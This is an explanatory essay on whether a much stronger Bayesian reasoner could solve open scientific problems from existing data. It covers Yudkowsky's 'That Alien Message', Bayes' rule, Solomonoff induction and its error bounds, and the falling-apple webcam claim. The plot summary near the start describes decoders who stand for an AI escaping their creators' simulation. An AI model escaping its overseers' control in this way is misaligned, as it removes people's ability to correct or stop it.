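# Whether existing data are enough to solve hard scientific problems, given a much stronger Bayesian reasoner

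## What exactly is claimed, and what would make data sufficient?

Scientists usually settle an open question by collecting new data, whether by building an instrument, running a trial, or waiting for an eclipse. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think much of this effort makes up for weak reasoning. They argue that people learn so little from each observation that a much stronger reasoner could solve many open problems from existing measurements. They usually picture a Bayesian reasoner, an agent that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Critics answer that the existing data often don't contain the solution, or that no feasible computation could extract it, so progress will still depend on new experiments. Forecasts of how fast AI could advance science depend on who is right, because a calculation is far easier to speed up than a clinical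 trial.

The usual starting point is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story and argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He meant it to change readers' sense of how much a mind could learn from very little data.

### The story of the flickering stars

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change brightness, about one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256 up or down. Astronomers record the changes as binary digits. The digits fall into groups of 32, and after 16,384 digits the sequence starts to roughly repeat, which suggests the rows of a picture. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits.

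After ten years of analysis, the two leading theories are that the grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 digits rule out the automaton theories but fit the projection theory if the objects have moved slightly. The third grid contains information about acceleration and leads to a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. To guard against theories that merely fit old digits, the decoders sometimes show bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and test the students' models on the other 224.

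Much later the decoders conclude that they live in a simulation and that the senders are neither quick nor very bright. They get access to the senders' internet, read a handful of physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the experimenters had, and escape. The decoders stand for an AI and the senders for present-day humans. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He takes this idea to its extreme in an aside about a webcam and a falling apple.

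Yudkowsky measures efficiency against Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on the data. He would bet that even a superintelligence will never come close to it, though not at very extreme odds. He claims that human science falls so far short of this ideal that a reasoner could be vastly better than Einstein and still waste most of the data it sees. In a companion essay, *Changing the Definition of Science*, he gives a reason for the gap. Human minds are so noisy, he writes, that they need orders of magnitude more evidence to recover from a wrong turn, and academia as a whole is slower still.

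A story cannot be evidence that this is so, since its author decides how regular the alien physics will be. Arthur Frost, who adapted it for an animated video in 2024 with Yudkowsky's review, says explicitly that the decoders assume that the data follow mathematical patterns and that the patterns tend to be simple. The story's admirers seldom mention that the decoders also needed some new data, though very little. After a decade of brilliant thought about the first grid, they still had two rival theories, and 128 new digits ruled out one of them.

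The claim that existing data would solve the problems now open in science comes from Yudkowsky's readers; neither of his two texts states it. In the discussion under *Winning is Hard*, a post about decisions made with too little knowledge, one commenter called the story persuasive and concluded that a Bayesian AI with better hardware would have "more than enough data already" to solve protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its shape. Another participant answered that people had likened protein folding to the NP-complete problems, for which no known method is fast on every instance. The commenter then made a weaker claim, that among all the problems that look too hard for us, "some of them" would be solved quickly by better processing of existing data. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has since made the example famous. People in this debate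 often retreat from "enough data for this problem" to "enough data for some problems", and the shift is easy to miss.

### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

Bayes' rule states how a probability should change when data arrive. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before we consider the data. P(D | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(H | D), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis after we consider the data. When we compare two hypotheses, P(D) cancels, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

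Suppose a vial holds either compound A or compound B, and a chemist, going by its place on the shelf, gives A a probability of 1 in 5. The prior odds of A against B are 1 to 4. A spectral line appears in 80% of readings of A and 10% of readings of B. If the chemist takes a reading and sees the line, the likelihood ratio is 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 4 and the probability of A rises to two thirds. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so this reading provided three bits. A second independent reading with the same result would add three more and raise the probability of A to about 94%.

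A photocopy of the first reading would add nothing. A thousand new readings would also add nothing if they were taken at a wavelength where A and B look alike, because the likelihood ratio there is always 1. Statisticians then call the answer "not identifiable", meaning that no amount of that kind of data could distinguish it from the alternatives.

*That Alien Message* accepts both of these limits and adds one about raw data. A single binary digit, which engineers also call a "bit", eliminates at most half of the remaining probability on average. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next digit with certainty, and those that predict a 1 hold a share p of the probability. With probability p the digit is a 1 and eliminates the share 1 − p; with probability 1 − p it is a 0 and eliminates the share p. The expected share eliminated is 2p(1 − p), which has a maximum of one half, at p = 1/2.

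This ceiling is very high. Thirty digits that each halved the field would pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and the first grid in the story had over four million digits. A reasoner will therefore rarely fail for lack of raw digits, but the digits it has may not bear on the question. The computational physicist titotal, who wrote a reply to the story in 2023, gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with its lens cap on, which yields hardly more information than the camera of an old handheld game console.

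### Three senses of "sufficient"

People who disagree about whether existing data are enough often mean different things by "enough". Data are *sufficient in principle* for a question if ideal inference with unlimited computation would give the correct answer a high posterior probability. They are *sufficient in practice* if a feasible amount of computation can reach that answer. They are *sufficient for use* if the answer is certain and precise enough to act on without further measurement.

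Encryption shows the difference between the first two senses. A few blocks of text and their encrypted versions are normally enough to identify a single 128-bit key, so the data are sufficient in principle. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Unless someone finds a weakness in the cipher, the data are insufficient in practice. In many medical cases, the data are sufficient in the first two senses but not the third. For example, a 90% probability that a compound is harmless is a strong reason to study it, but is too low to justify prescribing it.

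In all three senses, whether data are sufficient depends on the prior, the question and the required confidence. The number of bits a reasoner needs is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required odds to the prior odds. If the chemist wants to be 95% sure of compound A, the required odds are 19 to 1, which takes a little over six bits from a prior of 1 in 5 and a little over fourteen from a prior of 1 in 1,000. The same spectrum can therefore be more than enough for a chemist with good background knowledge and far too little for one without it. It can also be enough to identify the compound but not to determine its purity.

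The definition also requires the answer to be *correct*. A reasoner can assign a high posterior to a false theory if the data happen to be misleading or if its prior gives the truth almost no probability, and it can't distinguish this from success. Usually only a new observation exposes the mistake.

### The steps and the versions of the claim

Existing data can solve an open problem outright only if they strongly favour the right answer over its rivals, a feasible computation can find that answer, and nobody needs a further measurement before using it. Efficient reasoning helps most with finding the answer. It cannot recover a difference that the instruments never recorded, and it does little to shorten a safety trial that a regulator will demand regardless of the posterior.

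The requirements also compound. If the data discriminate well enough for seven in ten open problems, computation succeeds for seven in ten of those, and seven in ten of those that remain need no further measurement, then about one in three open problems would meet all three requirements. These figures are generous and chosen only for illustration.

How much this matters depends on the version of the claim:

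- The strong version is that existing data would let a much better reasoner solve most hard scientific problems.
- The moderate version is that they would let it solve many.
- The weak version is that they would let it solve some, and that it would need far fewer experiments than people do for the rest.

These versions call for different evidence. A few real discoveries from old data would establish the first half of the weak version. Establishing the strong version would take something like a fair sample of open problems. A list of successes could not do it, because people draw up such lists after the fact and leave out the problems that weren't solved. One problem that plainly needs a new instrument would not count against the moderate version. In much of the argument about Yudkowsky's story, critics refute the strong version while defenders hold the weak one.

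### What counts as existing data

"Existing data" can mean raw measurements, the published papers that summarise them, or unpublished results. A paper may report only an average and an error bar where the instrument recorded millions of values, and no reasoner can use the average to recover a pattern that averaging removed. The claim that existing data are enough may therefore be true of everything ever recorded but false of the literature that current AI systems train on.

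Unpublished results are more common than outsiders might expect. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built a test for AI models from problems that physicists had solved but never written up. They chose such problems because a model may have memorised anything that has appeared online. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the great majority of them. It could derive the unpublished answers because established theory already determined them. In contrast, a reasoner without access to an unpublished table of measurements would generally have to repeat the measurements.

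### Why mathematical proofs do not test the claim

In 2026 AI produced proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, working with the company's model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

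The proof used no measurements. The axioms of mathematics already determined the answer in 1859, and an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation could have found the proof from them alone. The axioms were therefore sufficient in principle, but for 167 years nobody could make them sufficient in practice. The proof is striking evidence that stronger reasoning can close that kind of gap. It is not evidence about whether a telescope archive or a genetic database contains the answer to a question in astronomy or medicine.

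Mathematics also offers a kind of feedback that the empirical sciences lack. Neuroskeptic (2026), a neuroscientist reacting to the news in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, points out that the proof checker Lean rejects false steps, so an AI can try a vast number of approaches and build safely on whatever survives. Scientists can never be perfectly confident in their data. Neuroskeptic expects physics to gain quickly, because so much of the work there is getting the mathematics right, but adds that a lack of proofs almost never holds biology back.

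The physicist Adam Frank (2026) takes a firmer position in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* He says that mathematics, like chess, has formal rules, while the rest of science advances by experiment. He adds that even Einstein relied on years of other people's work with metal, glass and wire. Einstein did need those measurements, but most of them existed before he began, which is the situation Yudkowsky's followers have in mind.

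### The main positions

Yudkowsky holds that human reasoning wastes so much evidence that a far better reasoner would need enormously less of it. titotal agrees that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same information, but thinks it would still need experiments that isolate one variable at a time. The participant who brought up NP-completeness under *Winning is Hard* raises a computational objection, that the data may well determine the answer but finding it could take too much computation. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes the limit to the observations themselves, as in weather forecasting, where measurements are few relative to all the ways the atmosphere can vary, small initial errors grow, and long-range accuracy suffers whoever does the forecasting. Frank, like the technology writer Kevin Kelly,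 thinks that no amount of thought can replace experiments.

Some biologists think the problem is what their instruments record. *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？* (Ji Jingjie 季敬杰, 2026), a news report from a science forum in China, quotes the Stanford researcher Kejun Ying on single-cell sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in a cell at one moment. Ying compares training a model on such data to giving it a count of each letter in a book, without the text.

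## How little data would an ideal reasoner need?

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky accepts that each binary digit of data can eliminate at most half the remaining probability, but he objects when people assume that this limit must be of a familiar size. A supernova's power is also limited, he points out, but it is still enormous. For idealised problems, we can calculate the minimum data needed under this limit, and the amounts are remarkably small. How far this applies to real science depends on what the calculations assume.

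### Singling out one hypothesis in a million

Suppose exactly one of a million hypotheses is true and all start equally probable. If each yes-or-no observation rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, twenty observations are enough to identify the true one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Most real observations shift the odds without ruling anything out. Here the odds of the true hypothesis start at 1 to 999,999. Twenty bits of evidence multiply them by about a million, which makes them roughly even, because a test that strict passes about one false hypothesis on average along with the true one. Reaching 99% probability takes another 6.6 bits, for a total of about 27, and reaching 99.9% takes a total of about 30. Noise raises the number of observations needed, though not by much. If each yes-or-no answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, it carries at most 0.53 bits, so twenty bits take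 at least 38 answers.

Yudkowsky applied this arithmetic to scientific theories in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse to test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted the theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

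Yudkowsky thinks Einstein's confidence in his equations was less arrogant than it sounds. If there are 100 million possible theories, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to make the right one more likely than not, and about 34 to make it 99% likely. A physicist with only 20 bits would still have about a hundred candidates and no reason to favor the right one. So Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first wrote them down, and it would be an odd coincidence if he had only just enough. In this example, about four fifths of the evidence goes into finding a theory worth testing, and the public test supplies only part of the rest.

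The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein may have been "a lucky draw from the same process". If a hundred physicists each have 20 bits of evidence, and each picks one of the hundred surviving candidates at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one picks correctly, and we remember the one who did. Yudkowsky's inference about Einstein's own evidence is therefore weaker than he makes it sound. But identifying the correct theory still requires evidence, gathered either before the theory is proposed or through the tests that eliminate the wrong ones. A reasoner that could keep all hundred candidates in view would need about seven more bits rather than luck, and it would know which measurements could supply them.

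### Solomonoff induction, step by step

The example started from a finite list of equally likely hypotheses, and nobody has such a list for science. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that covers every hypothesis a computer can express. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it for non-specialists. In outline, the method has five steps:

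1. Write the observations as a string x of binary digits.
2. Choose a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.
3. Treat every program as a hypothesis about the source of the digits. Keep each program whose output begins with x and drop the others.
4. Give a program that is ℓ digits long the weight 2⁻ˡ, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each digit. Every extra digit halves the weight.
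5. To predict the next digit, compare the total weight of the surviving programs that continue with a 0 with the total weight of those that continue with a 1.

Suppose we have seen ten zeros. On some machine, a program that prints zeros forever might be 10 bits long, and a program that prints ten zeros followed by endless ones might be 16 bits long. The first program then has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs consistent with the data, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 64/65, or about 98.5%.

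The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare one thousand 9s in a row, which a very short program can print, with a random thousand-digit number, which the program has to contain in full. When the process behind the data, μ, involves chance, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of its outputs. In this form of the method, μ has the prior weight 2^(−K(μ)).

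### The bound on its errors

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor of this kind learns very quickly. Let M(0 | x) be the probability it gives to a 0 after the digits x, and let μ(0 | x) be the true probability. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, state the result as follows:

Sum over all predictions of the expected value of (M(0 | x) − μ(0 | x))² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

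For a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347. This is a ceiling on the total, even for an endless stream of data. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, stresses that the ceiling doesn't grow with the length of the data, so the errors on individual digits must shrink fast.

The proof uses the fact that the predictor is a weighted mixture that includes μ. The mixture therefore gives any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that μ gives them, so its log loss over the stream exceeds μ's by at most K bits. A gap of d between the two probabilities for one digit adds at least 2d²/ln 2 bits to this excess on average, and dividing K by that amount gives the bound.

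If chance plays no part, the halving argument gives a similar result directly. Suppose the reasoner always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and is never eliminated, so the reasoner can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however many digits it predicts.

A thousand binary digits take up as much space as 125 characters of ordinary text. If a process that can be described in a thousand binary digits had produced the four million digits of the first grid in Yudkowsky's story, an ideal reasoner's average squared error would be at most 0.00008, which corresponds to a typical error of less than one percentage point. These figures are the best support for his view that much more could be learned from data than people learn from them.

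### Prediction and explanation

The theorem concerns predictions of the data stream the reasoner is already observing, and many scientific questions are about something else. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a predictor can predict well without identifying the true process. If two programs print the same digits forever, the ratio of their weights never changes, so the shorter one keeps the greater weight even if it is the wrong one. A reasoner could forecast a patient's temperature almost perfectly without knowing which virus the patient has. Its past accuracy also wouldn't guarantee that it could predict the effect of a drug that no patient in the data received.

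The errors can also come late. Solomonoff imagines asking a system questions about algebra until it makes very few mistakes, then switching to linguistics. Its errors would probably increase after the switch. The bound allows for this because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, which makes the bound higher from the start.

Rathmanner and Hutter describe the opposite case, a stream that repeats one picture whose complexity is about a million bits. At the start, the bound allows for hundreds of thousands of errors. Once the reasoner has seen the picture, it should make almost no more errors, because the shortest description of the rest is "the same again". The bound on future errors depends mainly on how much more description the process needs, given the data so far. Similarly, existing data should help a lot with questions whose answers can be described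 briefly in terms of what scientists have already recorded, and little with other questions.

### Simple rules in complicated data

K(μ) measures the complexity of everything in the stream, including parts irrelevant to the question. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic account of which films exist is very complex, and the standard bound includes that complexity too.

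They therefore asked how quickly the method learns a simple pattern inside an arbitrary stream, such as every second digit copying the one before it. Earlier work had shown that the errors on the copied digits approach zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the sum of these errors can still be infinite, though it grows very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but their upper bound on it rises exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, and they don't know whether a much smaller upper bound exists. For labelled examples, such as films marked "colour" or "black-and-white", they found an upper bound that rises only polynomially if the rule runs within a fixed time limit.

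The streams that make the sum infinite are worst cases. They are uncomputable, and any computable process has probability zero of producing one. But the strong guarantee of 347 does not automatically apply to the case that matters for science, a short law of nature hidden in messy data.

Solomonoff's partial remedy applies to data that arrive as pairs of questions and answers. The reasoner models only the answers and takes the questions as given. Its total squared error is less than k × ln 2, where k is the length in bits of the rule that produces the answers. For a 1,000-bit rule, this limit is about 693, however complicated the questions are. A table of drug doses and patients' responses is already divided into questions and answers, but somebody would have to divide webcam video before the reasoner could use this method.

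### When data are few

K also depends on the reference machine. A program written for one machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it, so the two values of K can differ by at most the length of a translator. If the translator takes 500 bits, a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits on the first machine has a complexity of at most 1,500 bits on the second. The bound then rises from 347 to at most 520, a difference that hardly matters over a million predictions.

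The choice of universal Turing machine can matter a great deal when there are few data. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) points out that on some machines, a program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones is shorter than a program that prints only zeros. A reasoner using such a machine would expect a one after seeing ten zeros. Nothing in the mathematics makes this machine less legitimate than a more natural one. Rathmanner and Hutter agree that for any short string we can choose a machine that predicts whatever continuation we like, but they expect the effect to fade as the string grows.

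Specialists still disagree about how much the choice of machine matters. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that the literature describes the method as highly dependent on the machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the specific choice matters little once everyone agrees on a suitably minimal machine. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that no prior is truly universal, because a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify "in any absolute sense". The disagreement is largely about how much data one has in mind. Someone who always answers "50%" has a squared error of at most 0.25 per digit, and so cannot reach the bound of 347 in fewer than 1,386 digits. Until then, the bound doesn't guarantee better predictions than always answering "50%". When only a few dozen measurements exist, the predictions depend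 mostly on the prior.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting all prior scientific knowledge in front of the new observations, so that the reasoner never has to predict from a short string of data. An AI trained on the scientific literature is in a similar position. It might need very few new observations, but only because its training data already include the results of many earlier observations.

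### An ideal that no computer can reach

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them, so nobody can complete the sum over programs. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics and search for Earths whose stars flicker in the right order. He adds that this would create infinitely many sentient beings inside the computation, and is glad it is only a formalism.

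Neth sees a difficulty in relying on computable approximations of the ideal method. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary by saying that all versions of the method converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the method is uncomputable by pointing to the approximations. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because different computable approximations do not always converge. A physical reasoner, however strong, may therefore keep some of the arbitrariness that the ideal reasoner loses in the long run. Its approximations also take computing time, which the error bound ignores.

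### Two rates at which evidence accumulates

How much a larger data set helps depends heavily on what we want from it. Suppose we want to measure how often a coin lands heads, and the true rate is 60%. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of flips. The number of values we can tell apart therefore grows as √n, and the information about the rate grows as the logarithm of that number, ½ log₂ n, plus a constant. That is about 5 bits after a thousand flips and 10 bits after a million, so a thousand times as much data only doubles the information. Each further decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many flips.

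Suppose we only want to know whether the coin lands heads 60% or 50% of the time. Each flip adds an average of 0.029 bits of evidence for the true answer. Statisticians call this average the divergence between the two models, and n flips supply n times the divergence on average. A thousand flips supply about 29 bits, give or take 9 by chance. Odds of over 500 million to one correspond to 29 bits. A million flips supply about 29,000 bits on this question, but only about 10 bits on the exact percentage.

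An archive can therefore contain overwhelming evidence for one theory over another long before anyone has thought of the better theory. Stronger reasoning helps most in these cases, because the reasoner only has to think of the right comparison. It helps much less with precision, because once a scientist has made good use of the readings, better reasoning cannot add many more decimal places to the result.

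Evidence accumulates more slowly when the rival hypotheses make similar predictions. If one hypothesis gives a coin a 50% chance of heads and the other gives it 50.1%, each flip provides about 0.000003 bits of evidence on average, so collecting 20 bits takes about seven million flips. In such cases, a better instrument can help more than a larger archive. When random noise limits the readings, cutting the noise to a tenth makes each reading as informative as a hundred of the old ones.

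When two models give the same probabilities to everything in the data, the divergence between them is zero, and more data of the same kind won't help tell them apart. This happens with the chemist's two compounds at a wavelength where they look alike. Rival causal models that imply the same correlations can be just as hard to tell apart, and Solomonoff induction would then choose between them only by the length of their programs.

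## What could be inferred from three frames of a falling apple?

In an aside in *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame, at least as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might still favour Newtonian mechanics. He adds that the first frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

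Yudkowsky gives two reasons. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it, and the laws of physics are not very complicated in an absolute sense. He adds that our own civilisation would think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

Later versions of the story are more cautious. A summary in the 2012 repost *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* mentions only "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. Frost's video script leaves out the apple and the grass.

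### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

The passage could mean that the reasoner would think of general relativity, or that the frames would give it evidence for the theory.

If Yudkowsky means only that the reasoner would think of general relativity, the claim is plausible, but the frames would contribute little. Solomonoff induction assigns some probability to every computable theory before any data arrive. A physical reasoner has to find theories through some feasible search, but one that was good at mathematics could arrive at curved spacetime without seeing the frames, much as Riemann arrived at curved geometry.

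Evidence is a stricter requirement, because the frames must be more probable under general relativity than under its rivals. In the 2023 reply to the story, titotal argues against a strong version of this claim, in which three frames of an apple would give Newton's law of gravitation a high probability, and one frame of an apple plus one of grass would give general relativity a decent one. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, since he ranks relativity behind Newton's theory. titotal accepts that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the reasoner would invent relativity, but thinks calling a hypothesis "dominant" implies that the reasoner would deduce it. titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the reasoner could use what it learned from the frames.

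### What the camera records

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second, each pixel covers one millimetre of the scene, and the apple starts to fall at the first frame. Three frames span 1/15 of a second, during which the apple falls ½ × 9.81 × (1/15)² metres, or about 2.2 cm. It falls 5.45 mm between the first two frames and 16.35 mm between the next two. The difference, 10.9 mm, equals the acceleration times the square of the interval between frames.

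If each position is uncertain by about a pixel, this difference is uncertain by √6 pixels, or 2.4 mm, so the reasoner knows the acceleration to within about 22%. By fitting the apple's whole outline, it might locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel and reduce the error to about 2%.

Without other knowledge, a reasoner can't tell how large the apple is or how much time passes between frames, so it can only measure the acceleration in pixels per frame per frame. Three positions also can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. A fourth frame could test this, and so could motion blur, because the length of the blur depends on the apple's speed.

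Under Newton's law, the apple's acceleration increases slightly as it falls, because the Earth's pull varies as 1/r², where r is the distance from the Earth's centre. Over 2.2 cm, the pull grows by about 7 parts in a billion. Relativistic corrections to Newton's law at the Earth's surface are of order GM/Rc², or about 0.7 parts in a billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The reasoner would mistake nearly all of the relativistic correction for a slightly different value of the acceleration.

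| Effect | Approximate shift in the apple's position by the third frame |
|---|---|
| Constant acceleration | 2 × 10⁻² m |
| Width of one pixel, for comparison | 10⁻³ m |
| Air resistance | 10⁻⁶ m |
| Growth of the Earth's pull during the fall | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| Relativistic correction, if the Newtonian acceleration were known exactly | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ m |

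The inverse-square effect moves the apple by about a quarter of the width of an atom. If two theories predict positions that differ by d, and the measurement has random error σ, one measurement supplies d²/(2σ² ln 2) bits of evidence on average. With an error of one millimetre, the third frame supplies about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits for Newton's law over constant acceleration. Collecting one bit would take about two million billion videos, even if the reasoner knew everything else about the fall perfectly, including the air resistance. The frame supplies even less evidence for general relativity over Newton's law.

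The posterior odds among the three theories are therefore practically the same as the prior odds. If general relativity takes 50 more bits to describe than constant acceleration, it is about a million billion times less probable both before and after the three frames are observed.

A longer fall would not change this much. After a full second and 4.9 metres, the inverse-square effect shifts the apple by only about a thousandth of a millimetre. titotal argues more generally that the first few images rule out a great many possible worlds, but frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

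### Other causes of the same fall

titotal's main objection is that the video shows an acceleration without showing what causes it. The camera could be on a spaceship that is speeding up. The ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it, with a centre millions of times farther away. Several commenters didn't find this so implausible. A reasoner that had thought of attraction between masses, they argued, would naturally consider large masses beyond the edge of the frame. It might also favour an inverse-square law, because in three dimensions an influence that spreads out evenly weakens in just this way. Both replies are about the prior. They make Newton's law a more reasonable guess, but the frames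 still contain no sign that the pull depends on distance.

The apples are far too light for their attraction to reveal the law. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, and correctly puts the force between them at roughly 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, but then gives the same figure for their acceleration. Dividing the force by the mass gives about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², more than ten times as much. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, not the tenth of a nanometre titotal gives. Alone in empty space, they would meet after about 30 hours, not five days. The conclusion still holds, because 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of the distance between the apples and nearly a million times smaller than a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To measure the attraction between two masses in the laboratory, titotal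 notes, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kg, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

titotal also treats two apples falling side by side as evidence against Newton's law, because they don't move towards each other. This is too strong. The law contains a constant, G, that the reasoner doesn't know in advance, and three frames would rule out only values more than about ten billion times the real one. A reasoner that thought G might be tiny would lose little confidence in the law.

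Frames showing two objects of different materials falling with the same acceleration would provide a little evidence pointing toward general relativity, though frames of a single apple can't show such a match. If each material could respond to gravity in its own way, equal accelerations would be a coincidence. If the chance of a match within the camera's error were one in ten, a match would provide about three bits of evidence against theories of that kind. In general relativity a match is automatic, because all freely falling objects follow the same geometry. But a match is also automatic if the camera is accelerating.

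The bent grass is ambiguous in a similar way. The shape of a uniform elastic blade that droops under its own weight depends on the weight per unit length times the cube of the length, divided by the stiffness. Doubling both gravity and the stiffness therefore leaves the shape unchanged. titotal points out that the reasoner would know neither the density of the grass nor the internal structure that keeps it upright. Even a reasoner that knew both would learn only the strength of gravity at one place, which isn't evidence for or against relativity.

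The classic evidence for general relativity came from much larger masses. titotal mentions two examples: the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree), and Mercury's orbit turns by a previously unexplained amount, which titotal gives as 38 arcseconds per century. The accepted value for Mercury is 43, while 38 matches the estimate that the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier published in 1859. Neither effect would show up in a video of an apple unless the camera also recorded the right part of the sky with extraordinary precision.

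### Light, shadow and texture

Commenters reasonably replied that the fall is the least informative part of the video. titotal agrees that a reasoner could learn a lot from the apple's shape, its shaded side, its highlights and perhaps drops of water on it. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move farther than marks near its edge, while some marks disappear at one side and new ones appear at the other. This pattern is a strong clue that the picture is a flat projection of a solid object. Some commenters thought the shading in a single frame would be enough to show this.

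In 2008, a reader commenting on *That Alien Message* spent five minutes making a longer list of what an AI could learn from a video of a falling rock: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the composition of the planet, the structure of the camera, the make-up of the light source and the colours that humans see. Another reader replied much later that the resolution might be too low to measure air resistance and that storing colour as red, green and blue destroys the spectrum. The table above supports the first objection, at least for an apple over three frames, since air resistance shifts the apple by about a thousandth of a pixel.

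The second objection matters more, because the most promising route to relativity starts from light. A reasoner might work out the laws of electromagnetism from optical effects, notice that they imply the same speed of light for every observer, and arrive at special relativity. That would give it a reason to prefer Einstein's gravity to Newton's, whose force acts instantly at any distance and so conflicts with special relativity. This argument would rely on consistency between theories, not on precise measurements of the fall.

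A webcam pixel holds only three brightness values, and infinitely many spectra produce the same three. If the reasoner guessed that the light comes from a hot body, it would still have to estimate the temperature, the sensitivity of three colour filters and the reflectance of every surface from those values. Chromatic aberration, the slight separation of colours by a lens, would show that light in the three channels bends by different amounts, but would not reveal its wavelengths. The reasoner could not infer the speed of light either, because light crosses a one-metre scene in about three billionths of a second, a ten-millionth of the interval between frames. The reasoner could guess a theory of light that fits such clues, but it would have much more trouble ruling out simpler theories of how surfaces reflect light and lenses bend it, which also fit.

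One commenter on Yudkowsky's story tried to reason from mechanics through electromagnetism and quantum theory to the stability of atomic nuclei. Several steps of the argument rely on guessing that nature is symmetrical in a particular way. The commenter found it hardest to work out what the objects are made of and what values the fundamental constants have. Even where mathematics can suggest the form of a law, somebody usually has to measure its constants.

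### Short laws and long descriptions

Other commenters thought titotal should have treated the superintelligence as an approximation to Solomonoff induction and counted bits, rather than picturing it as a clever physicist with a modelling problem. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky suggests that the true laws of physics might take about 500 bits to write down. Three uncompressed frames from a 640 × 480 webcam contain 22 million bits. On this view, the frames contain more than enough data to identify the laws.

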